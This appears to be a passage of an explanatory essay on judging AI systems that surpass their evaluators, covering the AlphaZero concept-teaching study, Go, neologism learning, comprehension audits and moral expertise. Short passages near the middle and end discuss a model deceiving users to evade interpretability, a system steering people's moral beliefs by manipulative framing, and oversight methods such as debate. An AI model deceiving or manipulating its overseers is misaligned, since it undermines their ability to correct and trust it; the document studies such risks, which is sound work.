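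Christiano and colleagues compare understanding such a system to being given computer code that simulates our universe and a program that turns the simulation into video. People might have needed thousands of years to discover the code, but given both, they could perhaps match parts of the code to familiar objects much sooner, and the right match might be obvious once found. Christiano and colleagues don't have a procedure for finding it, and in 2021 they were unsure whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of what remained to solve.

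If the system uses a concept that people lack, no existing word will translate it correctly. The evaluator can mark where the concept appears in the activations and collect examples of it, as researchers have done with concept vectors from a chess network. But people will have to learn the concept before they can judge how the system uses it.

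## Teaching the system's concept to people

If a system uses a concept that people lack, an evaluator can try to teach them the concept. People work through some cases unaided, study examples of the concept, and then work through new cases. If they do better on the new cases, they have probably learned something from the system, and they may be able to judge some answers that nobody could judge before.

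Suppose the scan-reading program responds strongly to a pattern with no medical name. Two groups of radiologists each find 5 of 50 faint tumours. One group then studies 40 scans that show the pattern, while the other studies 40 ordinary scans. Afterwards, the first group finds 20 of 50 new tumours and the second finds 8. Ordinary practice explains about 3 of the first group's 15 extra tumours, so the pattern probably explains the other 12. The researchers use biopsies to establish the right answers. They would also have to check whether either group now sees cancer in more healthy patients.

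If the researchers had instead counted how often the radiologists agreed with the program, the result would be harder to interpret, because people who learn a mistaken concept from a system will also agree with its mistakes. Agreement can show that people have learned the system's concept, but testing whether the concept is correct requires outcomes or some other independent check.

### Finding a concept in AlphaZero

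Chess suits this experiment because machines are far ahead of people and the positions are easy to show to them. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many human chess concepts in its activations. Human concepts may be a worse match for the parts of a network that matter most for strong play. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but the accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in deeper layers.

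Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't, and tried to teach them to grandmasters. They published the final version as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

Before it moves, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and prefers one of them. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept motivates this preference and that a list of weights on the network's activations, $v$, can represent it. Let $z_t^+$ be the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred continuation, and $z_t^-$ the activations after $t$ moves of a worse one. They look for the $v$ that solves

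$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \quad \text{for all } t \le T.$$

The product $v \cdot z$ measures how strongly the concept is present in a position, so the concept has to be at least as strong throughout the preferred line as in the worse one. All-zero weights would satisfy this, so a useful solution needs a difference in strength between the two lines. Minimising $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the weights' absolute values, makes most of the weights zero, which is meant to remove everything irrelevant. Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality if a plan works by avoiding something. They also compare the preferred line with several worse ones that branch off at different moves, which leaves fewer accidental solutions.

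They searched for these vectors in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. The stronger version had presumably learned something late in training that the weaker one had not.

### Filtering for teachable and new concepts

Most of the vectors were useless for teaching, so Schut and colleagues first tested them on another network. For each vector, they collected *prototypes*, which are positions where AlphaZero's preferred line satisfies the same inequalities. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it on some prototypes to imitate the final version's choices, then tested it on prototypes it had not seen.

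As a control, other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and they improved significantly less on the concept's positions. However, students trained on the prototypes also improved more on random positions, so some of the benefit may come from the prototypes being more instructive in general and not from the particular concept.

The teachability stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues then compared what remained with human chess. They ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network, and found the main directions in which each set of activations varies. Let $u_i^h$ be the directions from human games and $u_i^a$ those from AlphaZero's. The novelty score of a concept is

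$$\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^h \Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^a \Big\rVert^2.$$

Each term is the error left over after rebuilding $v$ as well as possible from $k$ directions. If the error is 0.30 with the human directions and 0.10 with AlphaZero's, the score is 0.20. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions did better for every $k$ they tried, which removed another 27.1%. About 17 of every 1,000 original vectors would remain after both stages.

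The score measures whether a concept is unusual in the games people have played. People can know a concept that scores as unusual, because it may rarely come up or grandmasters may reject it as too risky against a human opponent.

### Four grandmasters

Four current or former world champions took part. Each received a different set of three or four concepts. They first solved about four puzzles per concept, which gave a baseline. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together or described any concept in words.

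| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

Together, the players went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). A puzzle counted as solved when the player chose AlphaZero's move.

In one puzzle, the player moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first attacks with the bishop, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats it to that same square. The benefit appears only several moves later, when White can sacrifice the queen, the most valuable piece, for a lasting advantage because the pawn's advance has exposed Black's king. Without the pawn move, White would be losing. The player solved none of four puzzles on this concept before studying and two of four afterwards.

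All four players improved, but the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because by the usual formula any whole-puzzle changes that fit the published counts would have a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain could still be statistically significant, but it is much less certain than it would be with an error of 0.12. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

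The bigger problem is that the experiment had no control group of players. The grandmasters had just seen a dozen or more puzzles in which the natural move was wrong, so they may have simply learned to distrust natural moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think elite players are less susceptible because they look for hidden ideas anyway. The players may also have got used to the format. The researchers assigned the puzzles to the two tests at random, which prevents a consistent difference in difficulty, but chance still matters a lot with four puzzles per concept.

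A better experiment would give some players AlphaZero's solutions to equally surprising positions unrelated to the concept being tested. If they improved as much as the players taught the concept, the concept would have added nothing. Schut and colleagues used a looser control for the student networks, drawing positions at random from AlphaZero's games without matching them for surprise. The stricter comparison would take many hours of top players' time.

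Even a successful version would not fully reveal what the players had learned. Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind the bishop puzzle as using the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term goals, but admit that it isn't clear exactly what the concept's examples have in common. A player could pass a four-puzzle test with a concept that differs from AlphaZero's. The study also didn't ask the players to judge another program's moves, so it didn't test whether the training made them better judges.

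### Go players after AlphaGo

There is evidence on a much larger scale from Go. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of how AI has changed elite play, summarises research by Choi and colleagues on the quality of individual moves. Quality was fairly stable until early 2017, when a strong program based on deep learning became freely available. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two points within two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

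The timing alone doesn't prove that the programs caused the improvement, but military service in South Korea created something close to a control group, because Go players in the army had no access to the new programs. According to the review, Shin and colleagues found that these players did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

Go players can make better moves without understanding the game better. A professional can memorise an opening that a program often plays and use it without knowing why it works. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* recounts a comparison of 300 years of human games with a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, which found that the humans and the program chose the same moves much more often from 2017 onwards. This suggests that people copy the program's solutions and pass them on. Copying would also raise the measured quality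 of their moves, because researchers usually grade moves with a Go program.

Some evidence suggests that people do more than copy the AI's moves. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that both amateurs and professionals have noticeably improved with AI tutors, and that human games from 2018 to 2021 showed much more innovation in the opening. In the studies that *Computers and chess masters* reviews, more novel play was also associated with better decisions. But a player may have copied a move from a program at home even if the move appears in no earlier record of human games.

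To tell whether players have understood a move or only memorised it, researchers could test them on positions they are unlikely to have prepared, such as those after an opponent's strange early move. Memorised sequences don't help there, but a player who understands their purpose can often find an answer. Researchers could also ask players to predict when a standard move will stop working. Understanding would also matter for evaluation because the programs make mistakes. A player who only copied KataGo would misjudge groups of stones that form a loop, as KataGo does.

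### New words for a model's concepts

The chess players learned from examples without a name for what they were learning. In other subjects, people may need a word before they can discuss a concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argued in a 2025 position paper that existing vocabulary is inadequate for understanding AI, and proposed *neologism learning*, which adds new words to a language model.

A language model converts each word or part of a word into a list of numbers called an embedding. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, add a new word with its own embedding. They write requests such as "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the blank, and pair each with one reply that shows the concept and one that doesn't. They train only the new embedding until the word makes the model produce replies that show the concept.

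They tried this on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, with seven simple concepts such as brevity, flattery and wrong answers. They trained each new word on 2,100 examples. On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the behaviour in the examples.

The model could also describe some of its new words, although it had never seen a description of them. Hewitt and colleagues tested each description by putting it in place of the word and measuring whether the model behaved the same way, a method they call *plug-in evaluation*. Long descriptions, which a stronger model compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, closed 83% of the gap on average, compared with 39% for the best single-word synonyms.

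This test checks whether a description works on the model, not whether it means anything to a person. When asked for synonyms of a word that meant "a single sentence", Gemma suggested "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same word cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's median reply from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call words like this, whose effect a person would not guess from reading them, *machine-only synonyms*.

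A description can also score well without preserving the word's meaning. The long description of the word for wrong answers closed 127% of the gap, more than the word itself did. But the description was an instruction to reply with random words or strings of characters, which guarantees wrong answers without explaining which wrong answers the model had learned to give.

Most of the concepts were already familiar to people. The closest to a machine's own concept was a reply to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to its usual reply. Gemma produced such replies 67% of the time with the new word and 28% of the time with a handful of examples in the prompt. None of these tests involved people. Researchers could show people replies produced with a new word, then ask them to predict whether fresh replies fit it. People who predicted this correctly would have learned the concept well enough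 to use the word.

### Models that teach their users

Teaching with examples and new words leaves the learner to work out the rest. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes *agentic interpretability*, in which the model teaches the user through a long conversation. The model keeps track of what the user knows and has misunderstood, and offers explanations without waiting for the user to ask the right question. The aim is for the user to understand better how the model works.

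In their hypothetical chess example, a conversational version of AlphaZero detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slower positional play. It introduces a concept under an invented name, sets puzzles just beyond what the player can do alone, and answers questions. The grandmasters couldn't ask questions, and Schut and colleagues suggest letting future players try their own moves and see AlphaZero's responses. This would show a player why a natural plan fails, which the best line alone may not.

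Kim and colleagues present no experiments. They expect evaluation to be hard because the learner's replies make every lesson different. Language models could stand in for learners to some extent, but the results may not carry over to people. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) uses language models to test how easily other AI agents can interpret statistical models, but it leaves open how well those tests measure what people find interpretable.

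People can finish a task with an expert AI system at hand and learn less than they would have alone, which is a reason for caution about using a system to teach them its concept. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which programmers learned a new code library. Using AI impaired their understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, without making them significantly faster on average. The AI was there to help with the work, so the experiments don't show that a system designed to teach would fail.

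The method also relies on the model's cooperation. Kim and colleagues accept that it may be unsuitable for a model that deceives its users, and prefer to inspect activations directly when the stakes are high. They also suggest combining the two by altering the model's internals during the conversation and asking it to explain the effects, since a deceptive model might struggle to keep its story consistent. Even an honest model can mislead if developers reward it for its students' satisfaction. It would be safer to reward it for how well students later handle new cases without its help.

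### Examining people about work that AI produced

*Comprehension Audits* proposes a formal examination for people who approve research done largely by AI. The main concern is how much work AI produces. AI already writes most of the code at leading companies, and people may stop understanding it long before it becomes too difficult for an expert to follow.

Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and question the people responsible in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. Those people could use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. They would have to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it fails, and the auditors would follow up on answers that sounded rehearsed. Each important part would need at least one team member who understood it.

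Contributors need a thorough understanding of the design, the code's behaviour and the decisions made along the way, and good familiarity with the results. They don't have to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the field generally understands. If the team fails, any release that depends on the work has to wait until the auditors confirm that the gap is closed. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything.

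Auditors can't examine everything, so the proposal calculates how many random audits would detect a widespread problem. If a share $f$ of all contributions would fail, $n$ independent audits catch at least one with probability

$$1 - (1-f)^n.$$

With $f = 25\%$, 17 audits give a 99% chance. With $f = 5\%$, it takes 90.

Nobody has yet shown that audits of this kind work. They also need auditors who understand the subject, so they can't test people's understanding of a concept that only the system has. Because the audits measure what people understood when they approved the work, contributors would get too little notice to catch up. An evaluator who wants to know whether a concept can be taught at all should instead give people as much time to study as they need. The oral format would still be useful, because follow-up questions reveal more than a recited explanation.

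### Explaining machine proofs

Mathematicians now face this problem with the Riemann proof, which Lean has checked but nobody fully understands. Michael Rubinstein's draft exposition is an early attempt to turn it into something people can learn. Like AlphaZero's preferred continuation, the formal proof contains every step but doesn't indicate which steps carry the main idea and which are routine.

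Mathematicians can test their understanding better than the chess players could. They could remove one assumption from a lemma and ask a reader of the exposition whether the lemma still holds. A harder test would ask readers to extend the argument, without Claude's help, to one of the wider classes of functions that the proof doesn't cover. Lean can check any proof they produce, so their grade doesn't depend on whether they agree with the system that wrote the original. If they fail to find an extension, the failure would be hard to interpret, as with other unsolved problems.

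An exposition may also be good mathematics without explaining the machine's proof. While simplifying the argument, people might find a different, shorter proof of the same theorem. They would then understand why the theorem is true but could still be unable to judge the methods the system is likely to use next.

### What people may be unable to learn

The chess study provides little evidence of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire. Schut and colleagues looked only for concepts that a few weights can represent, kept only those that another network could learn from a small set of examples, and taught them to some of the best players in the world. AlphaZero's strength also depends on searching through very many continuations. A person can learn that a queen sacrifice is worth considering and still lack the memory and time to work out whether it succeeds in a particular position.

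People can often learn a simpler version of such a concept, but it may not equip them to judge the system. Suppose the scan-reading program combines 40 faint signs and is right about 95 of 100 scans. Radiologists learn the six most important signs and are right about 85, all of which the program also gets right. Their own diagnoses have improved. But when they use the six signs to grade the program, they wrongly mark it down on 10 scans where the other 34 signs change the verdict. They also accept its 5 mistakes, because the six signs lead to the same wrong verdicts.

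A good simplification can also feel complete. The grandmasters called AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and "very nice", but still missed more than half of the later puzzles. In one of the experiments described earlier, people who researched a model's long answers online became more confident in the wrong answers as well as the right ones. Asking learners whether an explanation makes sense is therefore a poor test. An evaluator learns more by having them predict new cases, and say how sure they are, before they see the answers. The most useful cases are those where the simplification and the system disagree, provided a biopsy, a proof or some other check can settle which is right.

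## Concepts with no agreed standard outside human judgement

No medical test or mathematical proof can settle whether a rule is fair. Suppose a hospital offers each donated kidney to the suitable patient who registered first. Doctors, patients and ethicists all consider this fair, but an AI system says it isn't. The system may have noticed something they missed, or it may have misunderstood the word "fair". Before looking for evidence, an evaluator has to work out what it would mean to understand fairness better than everyone else.

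### Whether a whole community can be wrong

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, the person answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" the person had always meant "quus", a different rule:

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

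Every sum the person has done fits both rules, and Kripke argues that nothing in their past behaviour or mind shows which one they meant. On his reading of Wittgenstein, others can still say the person means addition, but only because the person's answers agree with the community's.

If this is right, people have no grounds for saying that a system understands "fair" better than they do when its verdicts differ from everyone's. They would say instead that it means something else by the word. The system could still do better than any individual by making fewer slips or by predicting more accurately what the community would say.

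Kripke's account concerns when people may say that someone has a concept. He doesn't claim that 125 is the right answer to 68 + 57 because most people would give it. His account also has to allow for a community correcting itself. People trust a calculator over their own arithmetic because they agree on how to check a sum. Early opponents of slavery told whole societies that they were wrong about justice, and their listeners didn't think these opponents were misusing the word. A defender of the community view can reply that the opponents appealed to ideas their listeners already held, such as equality before God. An AI system could correct every community in the same way, but only with reasons that people would eventually accept.

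Hilary Putnam gives a different account in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). He imagines a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula. In 1750 nobody could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam argues that the English word "water" already referred to H₂O, so a traveller who called the other liquid water would have been wrong, even though no one could have shown it. A system that discovered the chemistry of water in 1750 would have understood the concept better than any human community.

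In *Individualism and the Mental* (1979), Tyler Burge describes a man who thinks his arthritis has spread to his thigh. He accepts a doctor's correction that arthritis affects only joints. Burge argues that the man was thinking about arthritis all along, even though he partly misunderstood the concept. The standard here comes from how other people use the word, so the example shows how one person can be wrong about a concept but not how everyone can. Putnam's water example allows for everyone to be wrong, because the chemistry of water doesn't depend on how anyone uses the word.

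Some philosophers think "fair" works like "water", in that a real property, perhaps to do with human needs and cooperation, guides how people use the word. If so, an AI system could learn more about that property than any person knows. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons objected in the early 1990s with a moral version of Putnam's planet. Suppose the consequences of actions guide moral talk on one planet, and duties guide it on another. If moral words worked like "water", the two populations would be talking about different things. But they seem to disagree about what is right, which suggests that no such property fixes the meaning of the words.

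### What would count as an improvement

Moral realists and anti-realists disagree about whether there are moral facts for a system to discover. Singh defines moral realism by three claims: moral statements can be true or false, some of them are true, and their truth doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes or opinions. If moral realism is correct, a system could understand fairness better than every community by being right about it more often, just as it could with tumours.

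*Epistemology Moral* (2014) sets out substantial arguments against this view. Some are arguments that there are no moral facts to know, and others that people would have no way to discover them. If there are no moral facts, no system can know more of them than people do, though it could still be better informed or more consistent. Other anti-realists hold that moral standards come from human reflection. On their view, a system could surpass people by working out what people would conclude if they thought for longer.

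In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. He suspects that there may be no objectively correct way to extend existing moral practice to such a case. People may still care a great deal that a system extends it in their way, even if they can't say what their way is. Teaching a system to do this might then be more like bringing someone up in a culture than teaching mathematics. Different people might also extend the same practice differently, so an evaluator would have to say whose way is the standard.

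Some evidence matters on all of these views. Suppose the system claims that patients who live far from a specialist register months later than others who are just as ill. If the hospital's records show no such delay, the system's argument fails on any view of fairness. If they confirm the delay, the system has found a fact that most people would consider relevant. The United States adjusted for late registration in 2014, when it began counting waiting time for a kidney from the start of dialysis, even for patients who registered later.

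### Goldman's five sources of evidence

People already have to decide whom to trust on subjects they don't understand. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. The novice has no opinions on the subject that are worth using as a check. Goldman lists five possible sources of evidence:

1. The arguments that each expert gives for their own view and against the other's.
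2. Agreement from other experts.
3. Assessments of the two experts by people qualified to judge them, including formal qualifications.
4. Evidence of interests and biases.
5. Track records.

The novice usually can't check the premises of an expert's argument or judge how well they support the conclusion. But the novice may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman treats this as an inconclusive sign of greater expertise, and warns that quick, smooth replies may only show practice at debating. The sign tells a judge little when a system argues against people it far surpasses, because the system could probably win arguing either side. It would be somewhat more informative if the opponent had similar ability, which is the idea behind debate.

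Agreement among experts counts only if they are at least partly independent. Let $X$ and $Y$ mean that two experts each believe a claim $H$. Their agreement multiplies the odds that $H$ is true by

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}.$$

Suppose the first expert believes 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so the first fraction is 4. If the second expert repeats whatever the first believes, the second fraction is 1 and the second expert's agreement adds no evidence. If the second expert examines the reasoning and agrees 90% of the time when the first is right but 45% of the time when the first is wrong, the second fraction is 2. Starting from even odds, the first expert's belief raises the probability of $H$ to 80%, and agreement from a second expert who examined the reasoning raises it to 89%.

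Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that the principle behind this argument isn't true in general. If disciples chose their teacher carefully, for example, their number may be some evidence that the teacher is reliable. But independent agreement is scarce when a system surpasses every human expert, because the experts may be unable to assess its claims and other leading models often share its errors.

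Goldman points out that qualifications also depend on agreement, because examiners certify people who have mastered what the examiners consider fundamental. A human examiner can therefore certify that a system has reached human level but not that it has gone beyond it.

Evidence of bias remains useful, because a novice can understand it without understanding the subject. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A judge can ask whether a system's developer profits from its verdict, or whether training rewarded the system for pleasing people. A bias that affects a whole field is harder to detect, and models trained in similar ways could all share the same bias. The absence of bias also doesn't show that a system knows anything.

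Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. In 2001 few people could have said whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look. Someone who repeatedly gets such questions right must have knowledge that others lack. This test works for a machine however far ahead of people it is, as long as the answers eventually become easy to check, which may never happen with moral answers.

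### Whether moral experts can have a track record

Sarah McGrath argues in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) that moral expertise can't be checked independently in the way weather forecasting can. Anyone can compare yesterday's forecast with today's weather. To check somebody's moral judgement, people have to use their own, and if their own were good enough to settle the question, they wouldn't need the expert.

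Moral deference is a puzzle for realists. If moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks, some people should know more of them than others, and deferring to those people should be as ordinary as deferring to a forecaster. Yet it seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong on someone else's word alone. McGrath favours one response, but her main aim is to show how hard the puzzle is to solve.

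The interview *Are there moral experts* distinguishes pure from impure moral deference. Deference is impure when the other person knows more about the circumstances, such as how farmers treat their animals, and pure when the difference is only in moral judgement. An AI system could earn a great deal of impure deference, because its knowledge of the circumstances can be checked against an ordinary track record. The interview also asks whether bioethicists should have authority over practical decisions.

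*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers another explanation of why moral deference seems suspicious. In any subject, it is odd to defer to someone who is no better placed to judge than oneself, and people generally regard each other as equals in moral judgement. If this explanation is right, nothing about morality rules out deferring to a better judge, but someone would still have to show that the AI system judges better than people do.

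The demand for an independent check may also be too strong. People can't independently check their own moral judgement either, so someone who insists on such a check should distrust their own judgement as much as the expert's. In *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, Sherman (2014) challenges McGrath's related view that people aren't entitled to regard their own moral judgement as more credible than that of those who disagree with them.

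Moral advice also has observable consequences. Suppose families who follow an adviser's suggestions about their quarrels usually find that the resentment fades, and nothing else important has changed. The best explanation may be that the adviser understands what people owe one another. Recognising the improvement takes only elementary moral judgement. An evaluator could randomly assign 200 families to advice from either the system or an experienced counsellor, and compare the two groups a year later.

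This reply is convincing for everyday problems but less so for the hard cases where a superior judge would be most useful. Doing the right thing can leave everyone involved worse off, as when someone reports a relative's crime. A new rule for allocating kidneys will help some patients and harm others, so judging whether the outcome is better requires deciding how to weigh the two groups against each other. More broadly, Cholbi argues that a moral expert must meet one condition about knowledge and another about testimony, and that neither is independent of moral theory. Evaluators who hold different theories might therefore certify different systems.

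History provides a partial substitute for a track record. Around 1785, Jeremy Bentham argued in unpublished notes against punishing sex between men, which was then a capital crime in England. As with past scientific discoveries, a developer could train a model only on texts from before then and test whether its moral verdicts anticipate later changes in opinion, as Bentham's did. The test would still use present opinion as the standard, but the model would not have influenced that opinion, so agreement would be more informative than if the model had first discussed the question with the judge.

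### Reflective equilibrium

Evaluators could also treat the system as an adviser whose reasons people consider for themselves. Reflective equilibrium, a term from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), describes how people might do this. They start with firm judgements about particular cases and look for principles that fit them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, they revise one or the other until their principles and judgements all fit together. In Carlsmith's description, judgements about cases carry real but limited weight, and a principle can also gain support from being simple or plausible in itself.

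In the kidney example, people begin with the principle that whoever registered first should go first. The system then describes two patients who fell ill on the same day, one of whom registered eight months after the other because the nearest specialist was far away. If people find it arbitrary to favour the patient who registered first, they might count waiting time from the start of dialysis instead. They should then test the new principle on further cases, such as patients whose doctors started dialysis unusually early.

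To turn this into a test, an evaluator records people's judgements, gives them the system's reasons, and records their judgements again. Over the next several months, the same people hear the best objections, and then they answer a third time. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people call the rule unfair at first, 700 do so after hearing the system's reasons, and 650 still do at the end. The system has led many people to a judgement they stand by. If only 250 still called the rule unfair at the end, most of the effect would have been temporary.

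How much this shows depends on the earlier dispute. If moral standards come from human reflection, a lasting revision nearly amounts to being right. For a realist, it is evidence only to the extent that reflection leads people towards the moral facts. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argue in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010) that it may not, since a person who starts with monstrous convictions could apply the method flawlessly and end up with equally monstrous ones. A system that is right can also fail the test. Slave owners had strong motives to reject good arguments against slavery, and many did so all their lives.

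### When persuasion looks like reflection

A system that predicts people's reactions well could produce the same lasting change in their beliefs with bad reasons. Cult members also stand by their new beliefs. Carlsmith describes a system that can predict how people's answer to a question will depend on how it explains the question. Choosing the explanation then amounts to choosing the answer, even if every sentence in it is true. He adds that people have only a rough idea of where manipulation begins. Brainwashing clearly counts, but emotional rhetoric may or may not.

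As a safeguard, Rawls counted only judgements that people make calmly and with nothing to gain from the answer. This excludes some bad influences, but a skilful argument can still sway people who meet both conditions. Several proposals therefore test the reasons given for a judgement. According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert evaluate whether a model's justification survives critical scrutiny. Debate is another way to test reasons.

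Carlsmith's example suggests the further precaution of giving randomly chosen groups different explanations of the same question. If their answers differ, the wording is affecting them. The evaluator can also have the system argue for opposite conclusions. Suppose 40% of people consider a policy unfair beforehand. If 70% do after the system argues that it is unfair, and 12% do after it argues that it is fair, the system can move people about equally far in either direction, so their agreement is weak evidence. If the second figure is 37% instead, the reasons for calling the policy unfair seem stronger, though people may just have been more willing to hear them.

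In an earlier essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith suggests a test with known answers. Researchers would write philosophical arguments with subtle mistakes, find people who don't notice the mistakes, and see whether an oversight method such as debate helps those people find them. An evaluator who knows how often people accept planted errors has a much better idea of how far to trust their considered agreement.

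### Testing moral competence in language models

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar criticise existing moral tests of language models for focusing mainly on whether the models match human judgements. A model could pass such a test by predicting the results of opinion polls. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* reports that tests also define moral competence differently, and so reach different conclusions about the same abilities. Many tests adapt psychological questionnaires written for people, which are reliable only for test-takers who misunderstand things in the ways people do.

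In February 2026, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* in *Nature*. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them because of morally relevant considerations. They expect competence to be the best evidence that a model will behave well across the many situations nobody has tested. An account from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the co-authors is a researcher, gives the allocation of organs for transplant as an example of a decision that would require evidence of moral competence.

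Haas and her co-authors identify three obstacles. One is the facsimile problem, which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* describes as a model imitating the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the other two: moral judgements depend on many interacting considerations, some of which aren't moral, and a model can answer from several incompatible moral viewpoints instead of a single stable one.

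An evaluator can test for imitation by using cases that resemble familiar ones but differ in a detail that matters. In a standard philosophy example, a murderer comes to the door and asks where a friend is hiding. If the visitor is instead a paramedic looking for the injured friend, a model that still defends lying has probably matched the story to the textbook. As with the altered gene data described earlier, the judge has to know which details matter.

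Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, break moral competence into five parts: identifying the relevant features of a situation, weighting them, connecting them to moral reasons, reaching a coherent judgement, and recognising when more information is needed. They object to tests that point out the relevant features in advance, because finding those features is part of the skill. Their method still scores models against professional ethicists, so it gives no credit for considerations that the ethicists would reject or overlook.

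Other researchers avoid a human baseline. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) adds morally irrelevant details to scenarios and compares the features that models list as relevant before and after. Across eight models, the added details affected the number of features listed but had little effect on their meaning. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses a transitivity test, which checks, for example, whether a model that ranks honesty above loyalty and loyalty above obedience also ranks honesty above obedience. Both methods test consistency, so a model that always overlooks the same consideration can pass them.

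A system may be able to surpass its judges most convincingly at noticing relevant features, because people often recognise that a consideration matters once somebody points it out. An evaluator could ask ethicists to list everything relevant to 50 cases, then show them the system's additions mixed with decoys that sound plausible but don't matter. If the ethicists accept 80% of the system's additions and 10% of the decoys, the system has probably noticed things they missed. The result wouldn't show that the system weighs those considerations better than they do. People who agree on every relevant feature of the kidney rule can still disagree about whether it is fair.

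### Research that people can check only by argument

Fairness is one of many subjects where people have little besides argument to judge by. Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as a measure of how well a model predicts text. In sciences such as biology, people also have to interpret results and choose which experiments are worth doing, but they keep correcting their judgements with new data and mathematics, and he considers their record fairly strong.

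What he calls *conceptual research* deals with questions that neither experiments nor formal methods can settle by the time somebody has to evaluate the answers, so people can only think and argue about them. His main examples are philosophy, futurism and certain political debates. The category depends on which checks are available, not on the kind of thinking involved. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual achievement, but it doesn't count because scientists could test its predictions. A forecast about the next century qualifies because somebody has to evaluate it before events show whether it was right.

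Carlsmith is interested in AI systems that do research on AI safety. Much of this research is experimental, but some is conceptual, such as an argument that a proposed system will be safe when nobody can safely test it. He gives several reasons to be pessimistic about evaluating conceptual work. Disagreement in philosophy, ethics and politics is widespread and lasting, and safety researchers don't agree about which existing work is good. Mistakes may also be more serious than in other fields, because a company can repeat a failed training run but may not get a second chance after accepting a flawed argument that a dangerous system is safe.

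He also sees reasons for optimism. Analytic philosophers often agree on what counts as an original argument or a forceful objection, even when they disagree about the conclusion, so researchers can test evaluation methods on these narrower questions. Conceptual work also doesn't depend on slow physical experiments. In 2025 he already considered leading models better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates.

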